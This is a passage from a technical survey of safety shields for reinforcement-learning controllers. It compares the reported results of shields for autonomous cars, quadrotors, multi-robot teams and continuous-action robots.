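Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues made the other road users less predictable. In their simulator, a car must turn left at an intersection without traffic lights while another car and a pedestrian may cross its path. The other car yields to pedestrians and follows simple priority rules, but the simulator randomly adds −1, 0 or 1 metre per second squared to its acceleration. The pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second, with random variations, and uses only the crosswalks.

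The rule is (¬collision) U goal, meaning that the car must reach its goal without colliding on the way. The pre-emptive shield allows an action if the best possible driving afterwards would satisfy this rule with a probability above 99.99%. If no action qualifies, the car follows the safest policy. The learner is a deep Q-network that chooses between the same four accelerations as in the braking example. The car's path is fixed, so it can brake but not steer to avoid a collision.

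The rule includes reaching the goal, but the shield does not force the car to make progress. Each check assumes the best driving from then on, so a car that keeps waiting can pass every check. An agent that chose at random among the allowed actions took about three times as long to turn as the trained one. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulations per entry:

| Driver | Collisions, one car | Steps, one car | Collisions, car and pedestrian | Steps, car and pedestrian |
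|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 2.18% | 26.6 | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learner without shield | 0.20% | 14.8 | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Learner with shield | 0 | 22.4 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Random allowed actions | 0 | 76.3 | 0 | 87.3 |

The shield made the turn 52% slower with one other car, and 28% slower with a car and a pedestrian. But with only a pedestrian, the shielded learner was both safer and faster than the unshielded one (17.2 steps against 22.7). Adjusting the collision penalty did not achieve the same combination of safety and speed. When Bouton and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 points, with a reward of 1 point for reaching the goal, the unshielded car never left its starting position.

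These results are strong evidence that the shield works when its model is right, because the simulated road users behaved according to the same model. They do not confirm the 99.99% figure, because even with no collisions in 10,000 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, three times the limit. The threshold also applies to each decision separately, so small risks could add up over a crossing, as in the four-step example with actions A and B.

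Bouton and colleagues combined two separate shields for the scenario with another car and a pedestrian, as Cano Córdoba did for pedestrians in the car park. If no action satisfied both shields, the learner's car braked hard. This method does not account for how the other car and the pedestrian affect each other. For instance, the other car may stop for the pedestrian and give the learner's car time to turn.

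*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019), a second study by the group, put all three in one model of about 23 million states. It also added buildings that block the view, streams of cars and pedestrians, and noisy sensors that missed a visible road user 10% of the time. Five neural networks estimated where road users were, including hidden ones. The shield then looked up the probability of success for every combination of one car and one pedestrian, and used the lowest. The shield always included one extra car and one extra pedestrian that might be about to appear.

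In five scenarios with 10,000 simulations, no policy with this shield had a collision. In the busiest scenario, the shielded learner was about as fast as the unshielded one and roughly twice as fast as a driver with hand-written rules. Bouton and colleagues warn that using the lowest probability could make the car too cautious in a crowd. Each extra car also adds look-ups, and with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the program fell behind once there were more than seven cars and a pedestrian. Deciding every 0.5 seconds would give it more time.

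### Recorded traffic

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich replaced simulated drivers with recordings of real ones. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used highD, a dataset with 5.1 hours of traffic on German motorways. For each task, they removed one car from the recording and gave the learner that car's starting point and destination. The learner, again PPO with a mask, decided whether to change lanes to the left or right or stay in its lane.

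The shield checks manoeuvres each time the learner must decide, instead of relying on an automaton and a game solved beforehand. A program called SPOT computes every place that the surrounding vehicles could reach over the next few seconds, given what vehicles can physically do and some traffic rules, such as the ban on reversing on a motorway. Another program plans a trajectory for each manoeuvre, looking 2.7 seconds ahead, and adds full braking at the end to prove that the car could still stop. The car does not normally carry out this braking. The shield allows the manoeuvre only if the trajectory stays clear of all the predicted areas and ends in a state that remains safe. If no manoeuvre passes, a verified cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance.

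Krasowski, Wang and Althoff report that the shielded agents caused no collisions in training or in tests. The shielded agents also converged faster than the unshielded ones, which needed three million training steps. Before adding the shield, they compared three learning algorithms on the same task, and the best, PPO, reached the goal in 93.5% of test scenarios.

Recorded cars repeat the paths that human drivers took, whatever the learner does, so they will not make room for a merging car or brake when the learner cuts in. The tests therefore show how the shield handles ordinary human driving, but provide much less evidence of how drivers would respond to the shielded car.

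*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends the group's method to city traffic, using a dataset of recorded urban driving called inD. The learner chooses from up to 63 manoeuvres, each combining one of three lane choices, one of up to three directions at the next intersection and one of seven accelerations. Before an intersection, the shield calculates the earliest time at which another road user could reach each part of the car's path, and lets the car enter only if it will have left that part by then. The shield also prepares a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is either to brake to a standstill or to accelerate out of the intersection and stop beyond it.

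Again the shielded agent never caused a collision, and checking lane changes helped it reach the goal more often than the unshielded baseline. The safety argument assumes limits on how fast other vehicles can accelerate, and collisions that other road users cause by breaking traffic rules do not count as caused by the agent.

### Drivers who force their way in

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, tested what happens when other drivers break the rules. They used the CARLA simulator to model driving on two-lane and three-lane highways, merging from an on-ramp and leaving by an exit. The simulator gave the learner's car the exact positions of other vehicles. Traffic was slow for a highway. The other cars started at 5 to 6 metres per second, and the learner's car was limited to 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour).

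The learner consists of up to eleven deep Q-networks. The first can choose to speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lane, and the others each lack some of these actions. If the first network chooses an unsafe action, the program switches to a network that cannot choose it, and then, if necessary, to one with even fewer actions.

The framework uses an automaton to set rewards, not to block actions. Its four states record whether the car is keeping or changing lane and whether its distances are safe. The car earns a reward for speed in the two safe states and no reward in the other two. A separate table blocks actions. It has 16 rows, one for each combination of safe and unsafe gaps to the four neighbouring vehicles. If only the gap in front is too small, for example, the car may slow down or change lane. If all four gaps are too small, it may only hold its speed, which may not prevent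 a crash. The table cannot ensure that the car stays out of such situations, because nobody computed a winning region.

One of the baselines comes from Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest and executes the first safe one. Yan and colleagues also made some drivers force their way into the learner's lane when its car came near. An aggressive driver did this with a probability of one in nine and a cautious driver with one in 27, at most once per run. The table gives the share of test runs without a collision:

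| Scenario | Learner without shield | First safe action by value | Eleven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the older and simpler method was practically as safe as the new one. The two differed in safety when other drivers forced their way in, though neither prevented all collisions. On the three-lane highway, the collision rate of the eleven networks rose from zero to 13.4%, and their average speed fell from 7.3 to 6.7 metres per second. Keeping a safe distance protects a car when the one ahead brakes suddenly, but not when a neighbouring car moves into the same space.

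Yan and colleagues also report that the eleven networks had no collisions during training with forced lane changes. This result needs confirmation because it is hard to reconcile with the tests, in which 5% to 7% of runs in the same three scenarios ended in a crash.

### A test on a real car

None of these studies ran an automaton-based shield on a real or scaled car while it was learning. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) came closest in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, which used a prediction-based mask. They trained a policy in SUMO, a traffic simulator, then tested the finished policy on a real car turning left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

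A deep Q-network chooses between waiting and going at one of three accelerations. For each acceleration, the program predicts where the learner's car will be at every moment until it completes the turn. It assumes that the other cars hold their speed, and surrounds each with a margin that grows the further ahead it predicts. Isele and colleagues fitted this growth to errors they had measured in such predictions. If the regions of two cars overlap at any moment, the mask removes that acceleration from the network's choices, but it never removes waiting.

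The simulated car had no collisions in 20,000 training attempts. One version learned to keep as far from other cars as it could within the time limit. In light traffic it often waited a little longer than the mask required, and in heavy traffic it tended to go as soon as the mask allowed. A driver that used only the predictions and a fixed, larger margin did much worse.

The real car located other vehicles with six laser scanners and three radars, whereas most simulators provide exact positions. The car did not learn on the road, and all the collision and distance figures come from simulation. The test shows that such a policy and its mask can run on a real car with real sensors, but it does not measure how safe they are there.

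### Worst-case or lawful drivers

The main dispute in this area is what a shield should assume about other drivers. In a safety game, this assumption determines which moves the environment player can make. If the player can make any physically possible move, the guarantee holds however other road users behave. If it can make only lawful moves, the guarantee is that the shielded car will not collide unless another road user breaks a rule first.

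The argument for assuming the worst is that real drivers break rules. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff object to shields that predict only the most likely movement of other cars, because a collision can follow as soon as a driver does something else. The forced lane changes in CARLA support this objection, since they were rare but brought collisions back in every scenario. A shield that rules out sudden swerves may also let the car drive alongside another car, where there may be no safe action left once the other car begins to swerve.

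Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, however, argue that strict safety constraints can rule out every action when uncertainty is high, and that driving requires accepting some risk. If a neighbouring car may swerve at any moment, the shielded car can never drive beside it, so it cannot overtake. If every approaching car may speed up, the 45-metre gap in the lane-change example is too small, and a larger one may never appear in dense traffic. Stopping at the end of an on-ramp is also unsafe, because other drivers do not expect a stationary car there.

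Both Bouton studies and the one by Isele and colleagues take a middle position and assign probabilities to what other drivers do. Isele and colleagues also calculate how much safety depends on the other driver's cooperation. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. In their example, another car's position varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the margin is three times that, or 15 metres. The probability that the car comes closer than the margin allows is then at most 1/(2 · 3²), or 5.6%.

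They then assume that the driver also tries to avoid a collision. The standard deviation is 4 metres for the driver's own control and 3 metres for noise. If the driver uses two standard deviations of control to keep away, the margin grows by 8 metres. Only noise of more than 23 metres, or about 7.7 standard deviations, can then cause a problem, and the limit on the risk falls to 0.85%. This reduction of more than four fifths depends on the assumption that the other driver tries to keep away, so it is lost if that driver is looking at a phone.

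The evidence on how much caution hurts performance is weaker than the evidence on the danger of rule-breakers. The shield in the first Bouton study slowed the car down in two scenarios and made it faster in the third, but that shield was probabilistic rather than worst-case. In CARLA, the method that executes the first safe action took the exit in only 42% of runs, while the eleven networks, which also had to keep safe distances, took it in 80%. Much of the first method's low rate therefore came from what its learner had learned rather than from an overcautious rule. None of these studies tested the same shield under both assumptions in the same traffic, which would be needed to measure the trade-off.

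Engineers can take a middle course between the two extremes by adding particular violations to the model, such as speeding or cutting in, and leaving out those that would make driving impossible. The guarantee then covers the violations on the list, and its value depends on how well the list matches what drivers do. In a team of robots that all run shields, the designers have more control over whether the assumptions about other robots hold, because they can also restrict what those robots do.

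## Quadrotors and teams of robots

A car in trouble can usually brake and stand still, but a quadrotor, an aircraft with four rotors, slows down by tilting against its direction of flight and falls if its flight controller stops balancing it. This limits which commands a shield can check and which it can substitute. In a team of robots, whether one robot's action is safe may also depend on what its neighbours do at the same moment.

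### One quadrotor

Twelve numbers describe a quadrotor's motion, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. An abstraction that divides each into 20 intervals has 20¹² states, or about 4 quadrillion. With position and velocity alone it has 64 million, and with position alone 8,000. Balancing also takes hundreds of corrections a second, which would require an even finer grid. An automaton-based shield therefore leaves balancing to the flight controller and checks higher-level commands, such as "fly to the next waypoint" or "fly north at 1 metre per second". The simulated delivery drones described earlier, for example, only chose which neighbouring cell to enter.

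At this level "stop" looks like the natural substitute for an unsafe command, but a quadrotor takes time to carry it out. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, measured how a simulated quadrotor responds to velocity commands. Nothing happened for 0.24 seconds, and the speed then approached the commanded value with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. A quadrotor that receives "stop" while flying at speed v therefore travels another

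0.24v + 0.5v = 0.74v,

which is 0.9 metres at 1.2 metres per second and 3.7 metres at 5 metres per second. "Stop" is safe only if that stretch is free. A grid model in which a stopping drone always stays in its cell is wrong at any speed that carries the drone across the cell's edge. Backing away is no safer if the only camera faces forwards.

### A hand-built shield in a simulated forest

Lee tested a shield on a simulated quadrotor that flew through computer-generated forests. The quadrotor used PX4, flight-control software that also runs on physical drones. In each mission it had to reach three to six waypoints, 10 to 40 metres apart, within a time limit. Its depth camera covered 73 degrees horizontally.

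The policy was a neural network that learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, copying a planner that had access to the position of every tree. Plain copying failed in all 60 test missions because the network had learned to repeat its previous command. On recordings of a good pilot, this predicts the next command almost perfectly, since each command resembles the last. The network first succeeded after it had flown training missions itself, with the planner supplying the right command for each state it reached.

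The shield in this study is a hand-written safety filter that Lee added after training. It does not come from a temporal-logic rule or a safety game, and it has no winning region. It stores the points that the camera measured in the last 15 seconds, so that trees beside and behind the aircraft stay in memory. It then predicts where the quadrotor will be in 0.4 seconds and limits how fast it may approach the 24 stored points nearest to that position. If h is the distance to a point minus a safety radius of 0.55 metres, the highest permitted approach speed in metres per second is the smaller of

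1.5h and √(6h).

The quadrotor may approach the tree at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is one metre outside the radius, and at up to 0.3 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres outside. This limit does not affect motion past the tree. If the quadrotor is inside the radius, the filter pushes it away. Another rule caps horizontal speed at 0.7 metres per second in directions outside the camera's view, except when the quadrotor retraces its path. A further rule makes the quadrotor climb if it drops below 0.8 metres.

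The filter can also take full control if a stored point comes within 0.45 metres of the quadrotor. It flies the quadrotor back along its path for up to a metre, since that space was free a moment ago, then turns it towards the next waypoint and moves it forward for a second. Without this forward motion, a policy that repeats its last command might leave the quadrotor hovering indefinitely after the filter had stopped it.

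Lee proves that the quadrotor would never enter the radius around a single fixed point if it followed every command exactly and immediately. The working filter does not meet these conditions, because the aircraft responds late, enforcing the limit for one tree can break the limit for another, and the memory contains nothing about trees the camera has not measured. Lee therefore claims no safety guarantee, and "shield" here does not mean a verified component.

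The quadrotor flew the same 180 missions with and without the filter:

| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the last waypoint | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

Five other versions of the policy gained about as much. Missions that ran out of time had typically covered 71% of their waypoints. Repeated interventions and the speed cap outside the camera's view had slowed them down.

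The filter prevented many crashes and may have caused a few. Of the 180 missions, 98 ended in a crash without the filter but not with it, and 8 ended in a crash with the filter but not without it. In earlier trials on 36 of the missions, the quadrotor crashed 11 times with the first version of the filter, and the filter was in control in 10 of these crashes. Eight of the 10 collisions with trees were with trees beside or behind the camera. Lee then slowed the backward flight and applied the approach limits to it. With the revised version, the quadrotor crashed 9 times, 7 of them while the filter was in control, but 6 of the 7 tree collisions were now with trees in view. These counts show that the filter's recovery manoeuvres often failed, but they do not prove that it caused the crashes, because it takes control only when the quadrotor is already in difficulty.

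Because Lee revised the filter after seeing those 36 missions, the other 144 are a fairer test. On them the success rate was 52.1%, and crashes fell from 103 to 33. But these missions took place in the same 36 forests, so they do not show how the filter would perform in new ones. The trees stood still, the average speed was about 1.2 metres per second, and the software ran on a cloud server instead of the small onboard computer Lee intends to use. Lee plans physical flights only after the system meets safety targets that have not yet been tested.

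### One shield for the whole team

The number of cases that a shield must cover grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can stay or move in four directions, two robots have 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have almost 10 million. The number of joint states also grows exponentially, as it did for the cars at a crossing.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) first built a central shield, which treats the team as a single robot. At each step, the shield receives every robot's state and proposed action. If the combination of actions is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible, and it penalizes the robots whose actions it changed. This shield is built the same way as a shield for one robot and gives the same guarantee.

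Their example has two robots in a row of six cells, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. The abstraction contains only the distance between them. If blue stays and orange moves left, they collide, so the shield makes both stay and penalizes orange. The rule must also forbid blue from moving right while orange moves left, because the robots would have to pass through each other to swap cells.

A central shield needs constant communication with every robot, and it soon becomes too large to compute as robots are added. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested theirs with two robots on each of four grid maps and could not compute a shield for more than two on these maps.

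### One shield per region

Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. Each shield covers the robots currently in its region, so its size depends on how many robots it can handle at once, not on the size of the team.

The difficult cases arise at the borders. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, orange must request to leave one region and join the other, and both shields must permit the move. If blue is staying in cell 3, the shield for that region blocks the move, and orange has to stay in cell 4. The shield for orange's region must account for this possibility by keeping any third robot out of cell 4 until orange has left. With this precaution, the shields together give the same guarantee as a central shield. Each robot communicates only with the shield of its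 region, or with two shields when it crosses a border.

The table gives the average number of steps to the target after training. The last column gives the average number of collisions without a shield. No collisions occurred with either kind of shield.

| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields | Collisions without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
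| MIT | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |
| SUNY | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |

Robots with factored shields took 4% to 17% more steps than robots with a central shield, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute partly to delays at the borders. However, factored shields worked for four simulated particles that had to cross one another's paths. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded learners had about 207 collisions in one layout and 14,419 in another. The shielded learners had none, but they earned less reward than the unshielded learners in the second layout.

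The saving depends on the robots being spread out. If ten robots may gather in one region, its shield has to cover all their combinations, and the original problem returns. The method also assumes that "stay" is safe, as it is on a grid. For quadrotors, each region would need enough room to stop before the border, in case a quadrotor is not allowed into the next region.

### Shields that merge and split

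*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) aims to remove the delays at borders between regions. When two robots drive in line across a border, the robot behind could safely enter the cell that the robot in front is leaving. Its shield blocks the move because it has no information about whether the next region will admit the robot in front. A single shield for both robots would allow the move.

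In this method, each robot starts with its own shield, which covers only the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every time step, a program groups robots that are close together. The shields in a group merge into one, and they split again when the robots move apart. The program computes new shields when a group changes, when a robot is about to leave the area its shield covers, or when a shield expires. Robots therefore need to share their states and proposed actions only within their group.

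On grid maps with four robots, the merging shields and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but the robots reached their targets in fewer steps with the merging shields. Xiao and colleagues then tested the merging shields on simulated particles with momentum, which drift at the same speed when they choose "stay" and need a separate "brake" action to stop. The agents never collided in tests with 4, 8 and 12 agents. In one of the two tasks, groups of 12 agents trained with collision penalties instead of a shield averaged 38 collisions. Agents with a control barrier filter also never collided. They earned slightly less reward than agents with the merging shields in groups of 12 and slightly more in groups of 4, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

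The guarantee is weaker than that of a shield from a fully solved game. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that looking k steps ahead does not ensure safety forever. A one-step lookahead, for example, would let the corridor robot accelerate into the state from which it cannot stop in time. The proof by Xiao and colleagues covers the time a shield lasts but does not show that the next shield will find a safe action. A longer horizon makes such dead ends rarer but takes more computation. If all the robots gather in one place, their shields merge into one central shield, and Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows.

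They also tried the method with a learned model instead of a given one. A neural network learned to predict the particles' motion from recorded experience, and the shields used its predictions. The reported safety rate, apparently the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90% with 4 and 8 agents. This was better than penalties alone but far from a guarantee, since a rate of 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten.

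### Local shields without communication

If each robot has its own shield and the robots cannot communicate, each shield must allow only actions that are safe whatever the other robots' shields allow. Suppose two robots are on opposite sides of a narrow doorway. Each can wait or go, and they collide only if both go. A central shield allows the other three of the four combinations. With independent shields, if each shield must assume that the other robot might go, the only combination allowed is for both to wait, so the robots wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this example to explain what local shields can lose.

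*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) derives local shields from a central one. For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and adds actions for individual robots, as long as every resulting combination is safe. It also checks that each robot can still work out the shield's next state by itself. At the doorway, the algorithm might start with both robots waiting and then let the first robot go. It can no longer let the second one go, because both could then go at once and collide. The local shields therefore permit two of the three safe combinations, and the designers decide in advance which robot has to wait.

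The local shields give the same guarantee as the central shield, and the robots exchange no messages while they run. However, the method still requires computing the central shield first, and that computation is exponential. Melcer and colleagues report that agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with central ones in several tasks. In grid worlds, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in training or evaluation, compared with thousands when the agents trained without a shield. Multi-agent shields at the time also required all robots to observe the same information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

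Brorholt and colleagues divide the responsibility for safety before they compute anything, so they need no central shield. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which the first drives at random and the other nine learn. Each learning car measures its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second it chooses to accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, or to hold its speed. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

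For most of the cars, no strategy can guarantee the local rule "keep a safe gap to the car ahead", because a car cannot prevent the one behind from running into it. In the model, a collision stops both cars, and a stopped car can no longer control the gap ahead. The environment player in the safety game would cause that collision. Brorholt and colleagues therefore compute each car's shield under the assumption that the car behind will not hit it. The assumption is sound because the shield of the car behind guarantees it.

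The method requires the shields to be ordered so that each relies only on guarantees from earlier shields. Here the order runs from the back of the line to the front. Brorholt and colleagues exclude circular dependencies because if two shields relied on each other, both guarantees could fail together. The local shields then jointly guarantee the rule for the whole line without communicating.

Local shields took much less time to compute than a central shield. For three cars, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use copies of it. The researchers observed no violations in their evaluations.

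The order also helps with learning because the cars can learn one after another, starting with the one directly behind the random driver. Each car then trains behind one whose policy no longer changes. In contrast, a single learner that controlled all nine cars did not improve with more training. However, each car optimizes only its own gap, so the result may not be the best for the whole line.

Designers still have to choose the local rules, a task Brorholt and colleagues call an art. In a line of cars, responsibility divides naturally because each car must keep its distance from the one ahead, but when two drones meet head-on, the designers have to decide which one gives way. The guarantee also depends on every member of the team. If one car's shield fails, or a car without a shield joins the line, the assumption behind the next car's guarantee no longer holds.

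Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises by checking all of them at once. A contract gives each robot one promise in temporal logic, and the promises together must imply the rule for the whole team. At the doorway, the second robot might promise always to wait, so the first may go. The algorithm turns each promise into a safety automaton, combines the automata with the model, and keeps only local permissions under which no combination of actions can break any promise. Because the proof covers all the shields together, none of them relies on an unproved assumption.

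The designers prepare several contracts in this way, and the learning program finds out which one earns the team the most reward. At the doorway, it could learn which robot should wait, while the method of Melcer and colleagues fixes this beforehand. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can still reach the best safe deterministic policy, but only if one of the contracts permits it.

### Checking each step by simulation

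MAMPS (multi-agent model predictive shielding), a method by Wenbo Zhang and co-authors, extends model predictive shielding to teams of robots. It relies on a backup policy instead of an automaton or a safety game. As Brorholt and colleagues describe it, a program simulates the next step of the learned policies. If the backup policy could keep the team safe starting from the resulting state, the robots carry out the step. Otherwise, some of them switch to the backup policy.

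Usually only some of the robots have to switch. If two out of ten drones are on a collision course, the other eight can carry on. Trying every combination to find the smallest sufficient group could take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, simulations for ten robots, so Zhang and co-authors use a greedy algorithm to look for a small group instead.

This approach needs no table of joint states and can handle continuous motion without a grid, but it depends on the backup policy. If the policy is "brake", any state from which braking fails is treated as unsafe, even if swerving would have worked. Solving a game, by contrast, takes every possible sequence of actions into account. The method also assumes that the simulation predicts the next state exactly, so the guarantee does not cover disturbances such as a gust of wind. Finally, it needs a central program with information about the whole team, which Brorholt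 and colleagues regard as an obstacle to using it for large teams.

### Crazyflies that flew without their filter

Another way to avoid central computation during flight is to use a filter only in training. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams with a central control barrier filter and then removed it. Such a filter has at least one constraint for every pair of robots, so at least 3 for three robots and 190 for twenty. One filter calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, about a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

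As the earlier experiments on dependence would suggest, agents trained with SAC collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was simply switched off, because its corrections had made the unsafe actions they proposed look harmless.

Gadipudi and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The agents learned only from the actions they had executed, not from their requests. The researchers also generated artificial states in which agents were about to hit something, calculated the filter's correction for each, and trained the policy to imitate it. This second step, called distillation, supplies the near-collisions that filtered training lacks, without any robot having to experience them. The table shows collisions in simulation without the filter, after training with three agents:

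| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Most of the safety therefore came from imitating the filter. Reinforcement learning improved performance but reduced safety somewhat. With 16 agents, 99.6% reached their goals under the combined method, compared with 92.6% under distillation alone.

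Agents trained with the combined method used only nearby information and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three agents. Agents with a version of the reward-based method that Yang and colleagues used for their humanoid robot collided in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. Gadipudi and colleagues also tested their three-agent policies in larger teams. They found no collisions with up to eight agents, but with twenty agents at random starting positions, 3.3% of episodes had a collision.

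Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound on how far an unfiltered agent can intrude into its safety margin. In the simplest case, the agent sets its velocity directly. If it never approaches an obstacle more than ν metres per second faster than the filter would allow, it intrudes by at most ν/α metres, where α is a setting of the filter. With their value of α = 3 per second, an excess of 0.15 metres per second limits the intrusion to 5 centimetres, which is within the 7.5-centimetre margin. But the physical drones used policies trained for agents that control their acceleration. For these agents, the corresponding bound can be almost as large as the margin, so they relied on measurements instead.

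The drones were Crazyflies, small quadrotors whose propellers touch when the centres of two drones are 13 centimetres apart. They flew at a fixed height of 0.8 metres, between stacks of buckets in most flights and among virtual obstacles in three. A motion-capture system tracked them, and a laptop ran the policy ten times a second and sent each drone its commands. In the flights with local sensing, the laptop gave the policy information only about objects within about 1.1 metres of each drone. The drones flew at half the speed of the scaled simulation, with no filter running.

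In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Sixteen flights had three drones, and the other two had five, which used the three-drone policy without further training. In the flight with contact, three drones had to pass a tight row of obstacles, and two of them touched in the central opening. Both had closely followed commands that brought them together, so Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the contact to the policy. Eighteen flights are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

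The flights test whether a policy can do without its filter, so they do not show whether a filter or shield works on a physical quadrotor. The contact between two drones in the tight-row flight shows the risk of removing the filter, because nothing checked their converging commands. Removing the filter was also unnecessary for saving computing time. The laptop already had every drone's position, and the filter calculation for three agents had taken 0.3 milliseconds, while the drones received a command only every 100 milliseconds. Gadipudi and colleagues did not repeat the tight-row flight with the filter on, so it is unknown whether the filter would have kept the two drones apart.

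## Manipulators and mobile robots

The shields for cars and robot teams mostly checked a few named moves, such as "brake" or "stay". A robot arm needs a position or speed for every joint, and a wheeled robot needs a forward speed and a turning rate. If engineers divided each joint's range into five settings, a six-joint arm would have 5⁶, or 15,625, possible commands to check in every state. Many shields for these robots therefore work directly with continuous actions.

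### From a list of safe actions to a set

When actions are continuous, the safe actions form a set instead of a list, and the shield replaces an unsafe action with the nearest point in that set. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot on a line. Its position x is between 0 and 1, and an action a between −1 and 1 moves it to x + a. The robot must never go below 0, so the safe actions are those with a ≥ −x. At x = 0.3, they range from −0.3 to 1. If the policy outputs −0.5, the nearest safe action is −0.3.

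The search is harder when the safe set has gaps. Suppose a robot in front of a pillar must steer at least 10 degrees to the left or right. Choosing the nearest safe action changes an output of 1 degree left to 10 degrees left, and 1 degree right to 10 degrees right. A policy whose output varies slightly around zero can therefore make the robot zigzag.

The set of safe actions can also be empty. In a finite game, the algorithm checks every state and finds those without a safe action. A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the existence of a safe action in each state has to be proved another way.

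### Checking that a safe action always exists

Kim and colleagues write their rules in an extension of linear temporal logic that allows real-valued variables and arithmetic. Before deployment, a program checks whether the rules are realizable, meaning that the shield can always satisfy them. The rules pass if, for every combination of sensor readings and the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all of them. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules.

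Such a check may never finish for rules that refer to earlier values of a variable. Kim and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the rules to refer to the next step. For example, a formula that sets the position equal to the previous position plus the previous action becomes one in which, if x + a lies in a certain region, the robot will be in that region at the next step. They prove that this rewriting is possible if the current values fully determine the next values that matter for the rules, and that the check then always finishes. The model of the robot's motion must therefore be deterministic, which excludes a floor where the wheels sometimes slip.

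Their main test is a version of Mapless Navigation, a simulated task in which a robot searches for a target. Corsi and colleagues had used the task for their part-time shield. The robot measures distances to obstacles with a lidar (a laser scanner) that has 23 rays spread over the full circle. At each step it turns by a chosen angle and then moves forwards or backwards by a chosen distance.

The collision rules limit both movements. The robot may not turn right if any ray measures less than a threshold that the engineers calculated for that ray, and the same applies to the left. For forward movement, each ray at the front gives the condition

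if l · |cos θ| ≤ W/2, then a + H < l · |sin θ|,

where l is the measured distance, θ the ray's angle after the turn (90 degrees is straight ahead), W the robot's width, a the distance it will move, and H the distance from the lidar to the robot's front. The first part tests whether the obstacle is in the robot's path, and the second keeps the robot from reaching it. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres wide, with the lidar 20 centimetres behind its front, and a ray at 80 degrees measures 50 centimetres. The obstacle is only 9 centimetres to the side, so it is in the path. It is 49 centimetres ahead of the lidar, so the robot may move forward by less than 29 centimetres.

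These rules cover only the next step, which is enough here because the simulated robot has no momentum and can always stand still at that step. For a heavy or fast robot, the formula would also have to include braking distance, for the same reason that the corridor robot must not accelerate in cell 3.

### Avoiding loops as well as collisions

A robot that only avoids collisions may move back and forth in front of an obstacle indefinitely. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule against repetition. The shield stores the robot's recent positions, headings and actions, and forbids any action the robot recently took in the same place. To compare continuous values, it divides positions and actions into cells and treats values in the same cell as equal.

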